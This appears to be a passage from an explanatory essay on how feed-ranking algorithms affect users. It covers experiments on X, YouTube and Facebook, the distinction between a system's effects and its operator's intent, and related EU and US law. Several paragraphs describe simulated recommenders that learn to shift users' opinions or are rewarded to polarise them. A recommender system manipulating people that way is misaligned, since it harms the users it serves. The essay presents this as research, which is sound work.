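Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off for people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching a feed algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest the chronological one. X took no part in the experiment.

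| Outcome | Switching on (relative to staying chronological) | Switching off (relative to staying ranked) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Share who follow any conservative account | 11.7%, up from 8.0% | 10.0%, against 9.8% |

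Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. A small sample doesn't explain this, since the group that could switch it off was about three times as large as the group that could switch it on.

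Some participants let the researchers record the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts from conservative accounts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one. The share from liberal accounts rose less, from 32.0% to 33.0%, but was still about twice the conservative share in the ranked feed. The share from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, while the shares from political activists and entertainment accounts rose.

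Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. Suppose Dana has always used the chronological feed. She switches to the ranked feed, which shows her posts by activists she has never heard of, and she follows ten of them. If she switches back, her chronological feed will still include posts from those ten. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years already follows accounts they found through it when an experiment begins, so they will keep seeing those accounts' posts after switching to the chronological feed.

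The data fit this explanation. After the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who hadn't. There was no such difference after switching it off. An argument or piece of news can also keep influencing people after they read it, which would make the effects lopsided even if nobody followed anyone new.

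Differences between the two groups could also explain the asymmetry. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such characteristics, but the groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they liked to control what they saw.

The experiment also never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people, so it did not directly test whether the change in opinions lasts. Testing that would require users who have never had a ranked feed. Some would keep the chronological feed for 14 weeks, some would get the ranked feed for 14 weeks, and others would get the ranked feed for seven weeks and then switch back. If the opinions of those who switched back ended up closer to those of the ranked group than to those of the chronological group, the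 effect would have lasted after the ranked feed was removed.

These results limit what we can conclude from the Facebook and Instagram experiment. Its finding that a chronological feed left attitudes unchanged could mean that ranking had never affected them, or that ranking had already changed them years earlier. The experiment on X does not show that Facebook's algorithm had such an earlier effect, because the two platforms differ in their content, their users and the kinds of posts they rank highly.

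### Moving hostile posts

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including how many news stories, jokes, insults and posts from strangers people see. An experiment that moves only one kind of post can show its effect more clearly. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment, run on X without the company's help.

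The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that intercepted the ranked feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Before the researchers changed anything, such posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

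After three days of normal use, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a control group with unchanged feeds.

People rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). By the end, those shown fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than the control group, and those shown more were 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the warmer shift runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The experiment lasted only a week during an election season and included only people who already saw some politics, so the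 comparison with three years doesn't mean the effect would last.

Short surveys within the feed also found effects on mood. Anger fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 points when they saw more. The surveys after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions.

Neither change had a significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and shared posts. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, for example, compared with 4.96% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An operator might therefore be able to rank hostile posts lower without losing much engagement, although differences too small for this experiment to detect would matter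 on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

Piccardi and colleagues cut hostile posts by about nine-tenths. Switching between X's two feeds probably changes exposure to such posts far less, which could explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of X's whole algorithm on affective polarization. A type of post can affect people even if switching feeds changes their exposure to it too little for the effect to be detected.

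### Separating the system from the user

If a woman's video recommendations are full of extreme politics, the recommender may have pushed her towards it or may be giving her what she already wanted. Researchers have several ways to distinguish between these explanations, but each is incomplete.

One way to audit a platform is to set up automated accounts, or bots, that follow a fixed rule, such as always watching the first recommendation. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023) describes this as one of the two usual methods, the other being to work with the company. Bots give the researcher complete control over what an account watches. But a bot that ends up with partisan videos doesn't show that the recommender caused anyone to watch more of them, because a real person who ignored the recommendations might have watched just as many.

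Researchers can also use browsing data from people who agree to share it. This shows real behaviour, but a record of visited pages includes only what people clicked, not what the system offered them. A browser extension can record both. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) used one to log every post that loaded in its participants' browsers, then randomly limited each person to either Twitter's ranked feed or its chronological feed. The ranked feed contained less news, but the news was less extreme, slightly more reliable and less in line with the user's own politics.

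This differs from the result of Milli and colleagues, who found that the political posts in the ranked feed were more partisan. The two findings are compatible, because most political posts do not come from news outlets. A ranking could favour both the more reliable newspapers and angry remarks by individuals. Any method that relies on an extension is limited to people willing to install it, usually on a desktop computer.

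Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined bots with real histories. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a sequence of 120 videos that a real person watched, from a panel of 87,988 Americans who shared their desktop browsing.
2. Have four logged-in bots watch the first 60 videos in order, so that YouTube has the same evidence about all four.
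3. Let one bot continue with the 60 videos that the person watched next.
4. Have the other three rely on recommendations. One takes the first video in the sidebar, another takes a random video from the sidebar, and the third takes a random one from the homepage.
5. Score each video by the political leaning of its channel, and subtract the average for a recommendation-following bot from the average for the bot that copied the person.

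The researchers treat the difference as the person's own preference. For example, if the copied videos averaged 0.15 on a scale where 0 is centrist, and the videos watched by the bot that followed the sidebar averaged 0.09, the person's choices would be 0.06 more partisan than the recommender's.

They ran this for 125 histories, 93 with a lot of far-right content and the rest centrist. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. It was also larger after a person had watched several far-right videos close together, which suggests that these bursts came from a change in what the person wanted rather than from the recommender responding too strongly.

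In a second experiment, bots watched the same videos as a far-right viewer and then switched to a centrist viewer's videos. After about 30 centrist videos, far-right videos had nearly disappeared from the sidebar. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after a long far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube drew passive viewers towards extremes in early 2023. It can't show what happened before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender to reduce harmful content. The bots also watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, and all of a channel's videos got the same score.

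The gap between what a person and a bot watch may not be pure preference, because the recommender also affects what the person finds. Suppose every sidebar offers 29 moderate videos and one far-right video. Over 60 steps, a bot that picks at random would watch about two far-right videos, while a person who looks for them could watch 60, all supplied by the recommender. The method would attribute the whole difference to her preference, although she might have found far fewer without the recommendations. Her recorded history may also include videos that YouTube recommended, and earlier recommendations may have shaped her tastes. The experiment therefore shows what happens when someone stops choosing and follows the system, but not what she would have watched if the system had never existed.

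### Competence without proof of a goal

Ranked feeds clearly held people's attention better than chronological feeds did. There is much less evidence that they served people better in other ways. Twitter users wanted the ranked posts only slightly more than the chronological ones, and in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, changing the feed had little effect on people's overall view of the platform. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, and Guess and colleagues found none on political knowledge.

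The chronological feed is also an easy baseline to beat on engagement, because it doesn't use information about which posts people like. A list of the most popular recent posts from followed accounts would be harder to beat. For satisfaction, the feed that Milli and colleagues built from people's own answers is roughly the best possible with the same posts, so it could serve as the upper limit in a skill score.

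None of these comparisons establishes what goal a ranking system has. Suppose one feed ranks posts only by predicted replies, while another also gives conservative posts a bonus. If conservative posts get more replies, both feeds will amplify them relative to a chronological feed. To tell the two feeds apart, a researcher would have to compare how each ranks posts with the same predicted replies but different politics. Even finding a bonus for conservative posts might not show that the operator meant to help one side.

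A change in users' opinions doesn't show that a recommender aims to change them. In simulations, a recommender that had learned to change people's tastes could be identified because it showed them articles they seldom clicked on, giving up clicks at first to get more later. None of the experiments on real feeds looked for this pattern. Piccardi and colleagues moved the hostile posts themselves, so their experiment shows that the posts affected people's feelings, but not why X's own ranking had put them where they were.

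## Telling the system's behaviour from its operator's intentions

When a ranking does harm, the operator often says it never wanted that result, and critics often reply that it must have wanted it. Settling the dispute takes evidence about people as well as software, and depends on whose goal, if any, the system was pursuing.

### Goals that people set

Suppose a video app's ranker learns that thumbnails with surprised faces get more clicks and starts to favour them, though nobody at the company asked it to. On Popa's view in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, favouring faces is at most a sub-goal that the system found on its own in service of a goal people gave it.

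Popa accepts that such a system can be an agent in a minimal sense, because it is distinct from its surroundings and acts in them by itself, according to a goal or norm. But she thinks the origin of the goal matters. An animal's goals of survival and reproduction come from its biology, whereas an AI system's goals come from people who wanted to solve a problem. She therefore thinks the system's goals belong to the people who researched, designed and approved it.

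Popa's main example is mental health monitoring software that overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. The software's workings alone don't explain this choice, which makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. If the software fails a patient, she would look first to the designers, and possibly to the doctors who thought it suitable for that patient.

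Other philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm through something it learned and no person seems to be to blame. Popa thinks the gap appears only when people ignore human goals. She would judge a system by whether it fulfils its intended goals and whether it breaks other norms. A toy robot that learns to race around a flat and knocks a child over has met its goal of entertaining the child but has broken a norm of safety. One could also say that a feed that holds a teenager's attention until 3 a.m. has met its goal but broken such a norm.

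This argument is weakest where it infers whose goal something is from where the goal came from. Parents do much to shape their children, but an adult's goals are her own. Popa could answer that parents don't build a child for a task. Behaviour that serves nobody's goal is harder for her account to explain. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, some programs learned to cooperate even though the researchers had set the discount factor to zero to prevent it. The researchers' goals explain why those programs existed, but not why the programs cooperated. Popa's account is therefore more useful for deciding who is responsible for a system than for predicting what the system will do.

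### Companies as agents

An operator is usually a company, and it isn't obvious that a company can intend anything. List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that it can. Like the more demanding accounts of goals, his definition of an agent requires represented beliefs and desires, and the capacity to act on them. Economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents in this sense. List argues that if we need a property to explain something, we have a provisional reason to believe the property is real. The pedestrians on a street don't count as a group agent, because treating them as one explains nothing.

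A company's intentions can also differ from those of every person in it. Suppose three executives agree to launch a new ranker only if it increases viewing, does no serious harm and is legal, and they decide each point by majority vote.

| Executive | Raises viewing? | Does no serious harm? | Legal? | Would launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
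| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company launches |

A company can launch a ranker even though every executive thinks it shouldn't. List cites formal results of this kind to show that a group's attitudes need not match any member's. For the same reason, one executive's email doesn't prove what the company wanted.

List thinks that AI systems above a certain level of autonomy are new agents too, distinct from the people who made them. People answer for what a system does only to the extent that they operated, authorised or designed it. For a feed, those might be the employee who promotes a particular video, the executive who approved the promotion tool and the engineer who wrote the value model. If their shares of responsibility add up to less than the harm seems to call for, List would consider holding the system itself responsible, as the law sometimes does with companies. He would allow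 autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can act as moral agents or if somebody has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring machines to be moral agents is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that liability agreements can plausibly fill the gap only where there is already an independent case for holding the group responsible.

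Most feeds probably fall below List's threshold for agency, since he suggests that weaker systems may be best viewed as advanced tools. X's feed, for example, fits that description fairly well, because staff set its weights by hand and replace them every few months. The company meets his conditions for agency much more clearly than the feed does.

### The purpose of a system is what it does

The British management consultant Stafford Beer coined the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He thought that what a system does was a better starting point than good intentions or moral judgements, and he was still defending the maxim in *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002), an address he gave in Spain near the end of his life. Quality Digest quotes him as describing purpose as something that a good observer infers from a system's actions and their result. In one example, he concluded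 that the purpose of the railway was to discourage him from travelling by train, because the nearest mainline station was 40 miles from his home in Wales. He admitted that such examples could be absurd.

nelhage (2025) points out that the maxim has at least two meanings. An engineer may use it as a reminder to study how a system behaves rather than how someone believes it behaves. A critic may use it to suggest that when a harm persists, the people in charge probably want it. nelhage regards the engineer's version as close to a truism and the critic's as a useful rule of thumb that people can overuse. In *Systems*, Dash (2024) recommends a stronger version, starting from the assumption that a system's outputs are precisely what it was designed to produce.

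Scott Alexander argued against the maxim in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, saying that a system may fail at its purpose because the task is hard, or produce side effects that nobody wants. A cancer hospital tries to cure as many patients as it can, but cures about two-thirds of them. New York's buses are meant to carry people, and emit billions of pounds of carbon dioxide in doing so. In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, he adds that knowing a system's purpose can help us predict its behaviour even when it fails. For example, anyone who assumes that Iran's intelligence service is meant to keep Israeli spies out will expect it to vet staff and intercept messages, even if many spies get through.

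Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander*, replies that the maxim works when a bad result comes from how an institution rewards people rather than from the difficulty of the task. A civil service that rewards caution will be slow, whatever its leaders say about rapid change. Reddy also distinguishes the goals in individuals' minds from the purposes of systems. A system's founders, current leaders and staff may want different things, so it isn't clear whose goals would count as its purpose. List would disagree about companies, which he thinks have goals of their own.

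Alexander is right about the literal maxim. The Bing bug, for example, raised revenue, but that was not the faulty search engine's purpose in any useful sense. Reddy's version of the maxim does give us something to check. If an operator says its feed exists to connect friends, we can ask whether it ever tested a version that connected them better. If it did, and dropped that version because people watched less, we have good reason to doubt the stated purpose. If we know of no such version, the feed may connect friends poorly only because the problem is hard.

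Alexander also imagines a government department whose job is to emit carbon dioxide, and whose pipes people sometimes use to get around. The buses and the department might carry the same number of people and emit the same amount of gas. But if the buses became electric, nobody at the bus company would try to restore the emissions, while the department would treat the loss of its own emissions as a crisis. An operator's reaction when an effect disappears is therefore some of the best evidence of whether it wanted the effect.

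### Four kinds of effect

Much of the argument about the maxim arises because people lack a word for effects that fall between intended and accidental. One of Alexander's readers defended the maxim by saying that a side effect becomes part of a system's purpose when people know about it and go ahead anyway. Alexander replied that this dilutes "purpose" into incoherence. It is easier to give these known side effects their own name.

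| Effect | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | People wanted the effect, for itself or as a means to something else | Plans or targets that mention it, or efforts to restore it when it disappears |
| Foreseen and accepted | People expected it, did not want it and went ahead | A warning that reached the people who made the decision |
| Unforeseen | Nobody responsible expected it | No warning, and surprise when it appeared |
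| Produced by hand | Someone picked particular items or accounts and overrode the usual ranking | A tool's records, or a rule that names an account |

One effect can have two labels, because "produced by hand" describes how the effect came about, while the other labels describe what people knew and wanted. For example, the short-video platform deliberately promoted celebrities' bedtime messages but did not foresee that people would stay up later.

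The label can also change over time if staff discover an unforeseen effect and decide to leave it alone, since they have then accepted it. Crook's definition of an adversarial system avoids these questions because it requires only that a system behave as if it were working against the user.

### Facebook's reaction weights

In 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as worth five likes when it ranked posts. The public learned of this four years later from *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post article based on internal documents (Merril and Oremus, 2021). According to Nieman Lab (2021), the documents were among those given to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

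Like a higher weight on comments, the five-point weight on emoji reactions could lift a post that made people angry above one that more people liked. Facebook intended to promote posts that people reacted to, but its intentions about anger are less clear. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline singled out one emoji when the same weight applied to all five new ones, and called the harm an unintended consequence. The Cato Institute noted that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", and that a reaction people choose less often than a like may be a stronger sign of interest. At 27 to 1, "love" added 135 points to posts across the site for every 5 that "angry" added. But that total doesn't show which posts moved up, and if angry reactions were concentrated on a small number of divisive posts, those posts could still have gained a great deal.

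The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee's warning that the change could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones and "inadvertently" let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. So staff foresaw the effect, although it was unintended, as Techdirt says. To show that Facebook accepted it, we would also need evidence that the warning reached whoever set the weight. Facebook later cut the weight on "angry" to zero, which suggests that it did not value anger for its own sake. The cut is weaker evidence of whether the company had been willing to tolerate anger while the weight was bringing in more reactions.

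People often confuse this change with another from 2018, when Facebook began to score posts by "meaningful social interactions", giving comments, shares and reactions more weight than likes. In *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict*, Bernoff summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on internal memos, whose headline said that Facebook had tried to make its platform healthier but made it angrier instead. Bernoff calls the result completely predictable. That is a claim about what Facebook should have known, which is easier to make in hindsight. Only Facebook's own records or witnesses can show what it did know.

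### Promotion by hand on TikTok and Twitter

TikTok gives the clearest example of staff producing a result by hand. In January 2023, Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* revealed that staff chose videos to promote, a practice they called "heating". According to Gizmodo, six current and former employees of TikTok or its parent company, ByteDance, told Forbes that this happened often. The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral* explains that an employee entered the number of views a video should get and the system delivered them. Staff often used this to win over influencers and brands.

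According to press reports of internal documents, heated videos made up 1–2% of the videos people saw each day. TikTok told eMarketer that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds, and that only a few people in the United States could approve it there (*TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn't as algorithmically driven*, 2023). Both figures could be right if the first counts views and the second counts distinct videos. If 2 videos in 100,000 were heated and each got 750 times as many views as the average video, they would account for about 1.5% of all views.

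Users could not tell from the app that a video had been heated. According to the marketing agency Relevant Audience's *The Secret “Heating” Button*, TikTok's "Why this video" feature, which is supposed to explain why a clip appears, did not mention heating. The agency also reports that TikTok said it heated videos to offer users more varied content. An employee heating a video to add variety would enter the same kind of number into the same tool as one doing it to court brands.

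The reported promotion of Elon Musk's posts is harder to classify. In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk, who then owned and ran Twitter, was angry that his post about the Super Bowl had been seen far less than President Biden's. According to its sources, engineers then wrote code that let Musk's posts bypass the usual filters and multiplied their ranking score by 1,000. Musk denied that his posts had been boosted above normal levels. He had said that week that engineers had fixed two faults. One had stopped many of his posts from being delivered. The other had pushed large accounts down the ranking by penalising accounts for the number of people who blocked them, rather than the share of followers who did.

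A rule that named Musk would have helped only him, while a change from the number of blocks to the rate of blocks would have helped every account with a huge following. When Twitter published its code that March, readers found a label that marked whether a post's author was Musk. Twitter's engineers said they used it only to collect statistics. Such a label shows that a system can identify an account's posts, but only a weight or rule that uses the label would show that the system treats the account differently.

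### Google Shopping

An operator can also favour itself through a general rule, without choosing individual items. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google showed that service's results in a prominent box with pictures. Rival services appeared among the ordinary results, where they could be demoted by algorithms that did not apply to Google's own service. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in 2024.

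Google argued that it had been improving its results for shoppers. That could have been its real motive even if the design also took traffic from competitors. The Commission could use evidence of intent but didn't have to prove it, because EU competition law defines abuse of a dominant position objectively. The case depended more on Google treating its own shopping service differently from competing services of the same kind. An outsider could see the box on the page, but needed evidence from Google to establish which demotion rules applied to which service.

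### A tenfold jump in views

Suppose an account about gardening normally gets 50,000 views per post on a social platform. One morning its posts start to get 500,000. There are four main explanations:

- An employee has promoted the account by hand.
- The operator has changed a weight, for instance by giving more credit for saved posts, and people save gardening tips.
- The operator has retrained the model, and the new version predicts more reactions to this account's posts.
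- The audience has changed, perhaps because a celebrity mentioned the account or spring has arrived.

An investigator should first check that the platform has not changed how it counts views. After that, the best public evidence is a set of comparison accounts with the same subject, size and style. If the platform has started giving weight to saved posts, most of those accounts should gain views too. If their views stay flat, the explanation is probably particular to this account. The investigator can also look at who the new viewers are. If a celebrity had mentioned the account, more people would be searching for it and following it. If the extra views come only from people who don't follow the account, and fewer viewers than before like the posts, the platform may be showing them to people who didn't ask for them.

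The table shows how much the investigator might learn this way. The second column gives invented starting probabilities. The next two give the probability of seeing each piece of evidence if the explanation were true.

| Explanation | Before | Comparison accounts stay flat | Only non-followers see more, and like less | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion by hand | 5% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 47% |
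| Changed weight | 25% | 0.05 | 0.60 | 9% |
| Retrained model | 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Changed audience | 50% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 19% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the three numbers in its row, divided by the sum of the four products. For promotion by hand, this is 0.038 ÷ 0.0805, or 47%. The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Promotion by hand goes from the least likely explanation to the most likely, but the other three combined are still slightly more likely. With the evidence from the comparison accounts alone, a changed audience would have been the most likely explanation, at 75%.

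Even in a careful comparison, the effect of a news event can look like a change to the algorithm. In a 2024 study of X, Graham and Andrejevic found that engagement with Musk's posts rose sharply around 13 July, compared with other prominent accounts. A change to the algorithm could explain the rise, but a gunman shot at Donald Trump on 13 July and Musk endorsed Trump that evening, so many more people had a reason to look at Musk's posts.

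The operator can do much better, because it can run old requests through different versions of its own system. Suppose it takes a million stored requests from the day before the jump and changes one part of the system at a time:

| Change from the old system | Times the gardening account appears |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| New weights only | 1,100 |
| New model only | 1,400 |
| New list of promoted accounts only | 8,500 |
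| All three | 10,000 |

The list of promoted accounts explains most of the jump. The three separate increases add up to 8,000 of the 9,000 extra appearances, and the other 1,000 come from the changes acting together. The audience doesn't contribute to these increases, because every row uses the same requests. The operator could measure the audience's effect by running the old system on requests from the day after. As a further check, the operator could switch the list off for a random half of its users. If the account nearly vanished from their feeds, the list would be the cause.

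Change logs would show when someone added the account to the list, and perhaps who did it, but they may not show why. The employee may have wanted to please a friend, honour a deal with a seed company, fix an earlier mistake that had hidden the account, or give new users something pleasant to look at, and the line of code would be the same in each case. To choose between these motives, an investigator needs messages from the time, testimony, or a pattern across many decisions. For example, if every promoted account belonged to an advertiser, variety was unlikely to be the aim.

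### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders can usually get public view counts, records of what volunteers see, collected through a browser extension, and whatever the operator chooses to publish. These show what the ranking does. X has published code that lets anyone read the weights, but a tool for promoting posts by hand could sit outside the published part, so the absence of a rule from the code is weak evidence that no such rule exists. Most of what the public knows about operators' reasons comes from leaks, as with Facebook and TikTok, or from courts and regulators that can demand documents.

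Even a complete record of a feed's recommendations may not reveal what its operator wanted. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, distinguishes a recommender that learns to shift people's opinions because this brings more clicks from one that its operator designed to shift them. Kasirzadeh and Evans had simulated the first kind. Sparr simulated recommenders and gave some of them rewards chosen to encourage manipulation, including one meant to polarise users and another meant to do the opposite. He says that this does not show such manipulation is happening, or even that it is possible with present methods. But two recommenders could push the same readers in the same direction when only one operator intended it, and an observer could tell them apart by their reward functions but perhaps not by their recommendations.

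Milano and colleagues argue that a platform's own interests, such as selling the obscure items in its catalogue, may be legitimate but should appear explicitly in the recommender's objective. An auditor could then see how much weight the platform gives those interests without having to infer it from the results.

### How the law treats intention

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act addresses part of this problem by requiring online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. These must include the most significant criteria for what people see and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also describe any options users have to change the parameters, but they don't have to publish the weights. It is also unclear whether the article covers something like heating, because a tool behind 1–2% of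 views may not count as one of the most significant criteria. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating would be a first step.

Under Article 34, the largest platforms must also assess the risks that come from the design of their systems, including "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on areas such as civic debate and the protection of minors. An operator can therefore break the rules by failing to assess an effect it did not intend, or even one it did not expect but should have. Article 40 lets regulators demand explanations of how a recommender works and how the operator tested it, and lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks. Researchers do not always get the access they are entitled to. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public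 data.

In the United States, an operator's intentions can affect whether the Constitution protects its ranking. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards about content. She expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to user behaviour. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, suggested that an algorithm that shows people whatever it predicts they will like might differ from one that carries out human decisions about what is worth saying. Justice Alito, writing for three justices, questioned whether a decision is expressive if even the programmers don't know why the algorithm made it.

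Real feeds are hard to sort this way. X's feed ranks posts largely by predicted reactions, but people chose the weights, and some of its rules depend on what a post contains. Operators also have reasons to describe the same feed differently in different cases. A platform benefits from saying that its feed expresses its own views when a state tries to control its moderation, but it may prefer to say that it only passed on other people's videos when a parent sues over what the feed showed a child. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression. The law that protects websites from liability for what others post therefore did not bar claims over a dangerous "challenge" video that TikTok recommended to a ten-year-old, who died after attempting it.

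The lawsuits over addictive design depend mostly on what companies knew or should have known. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had harmed her mental health as a child. A company can be negligent without wanting to harm anyone if it fails to take reasonable care against a risk it should have foreseen. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which California allows only for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety, so an effect that managers foresaw and accepted may be enough. Both companies disputed the verdict, which does not bind the juries in thousands of similar cases.

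The European Commission reached a related view of TikTok in February 2026, under the Digital Services Act. It preliminarily found that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender made the app addictive, and that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm this could do to users, including children. A company can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision, and if the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has to show that the design created a risk and that TikTok did too little to assess or reduce it, but it does not have to prove that TikTok intended to addict anyone.
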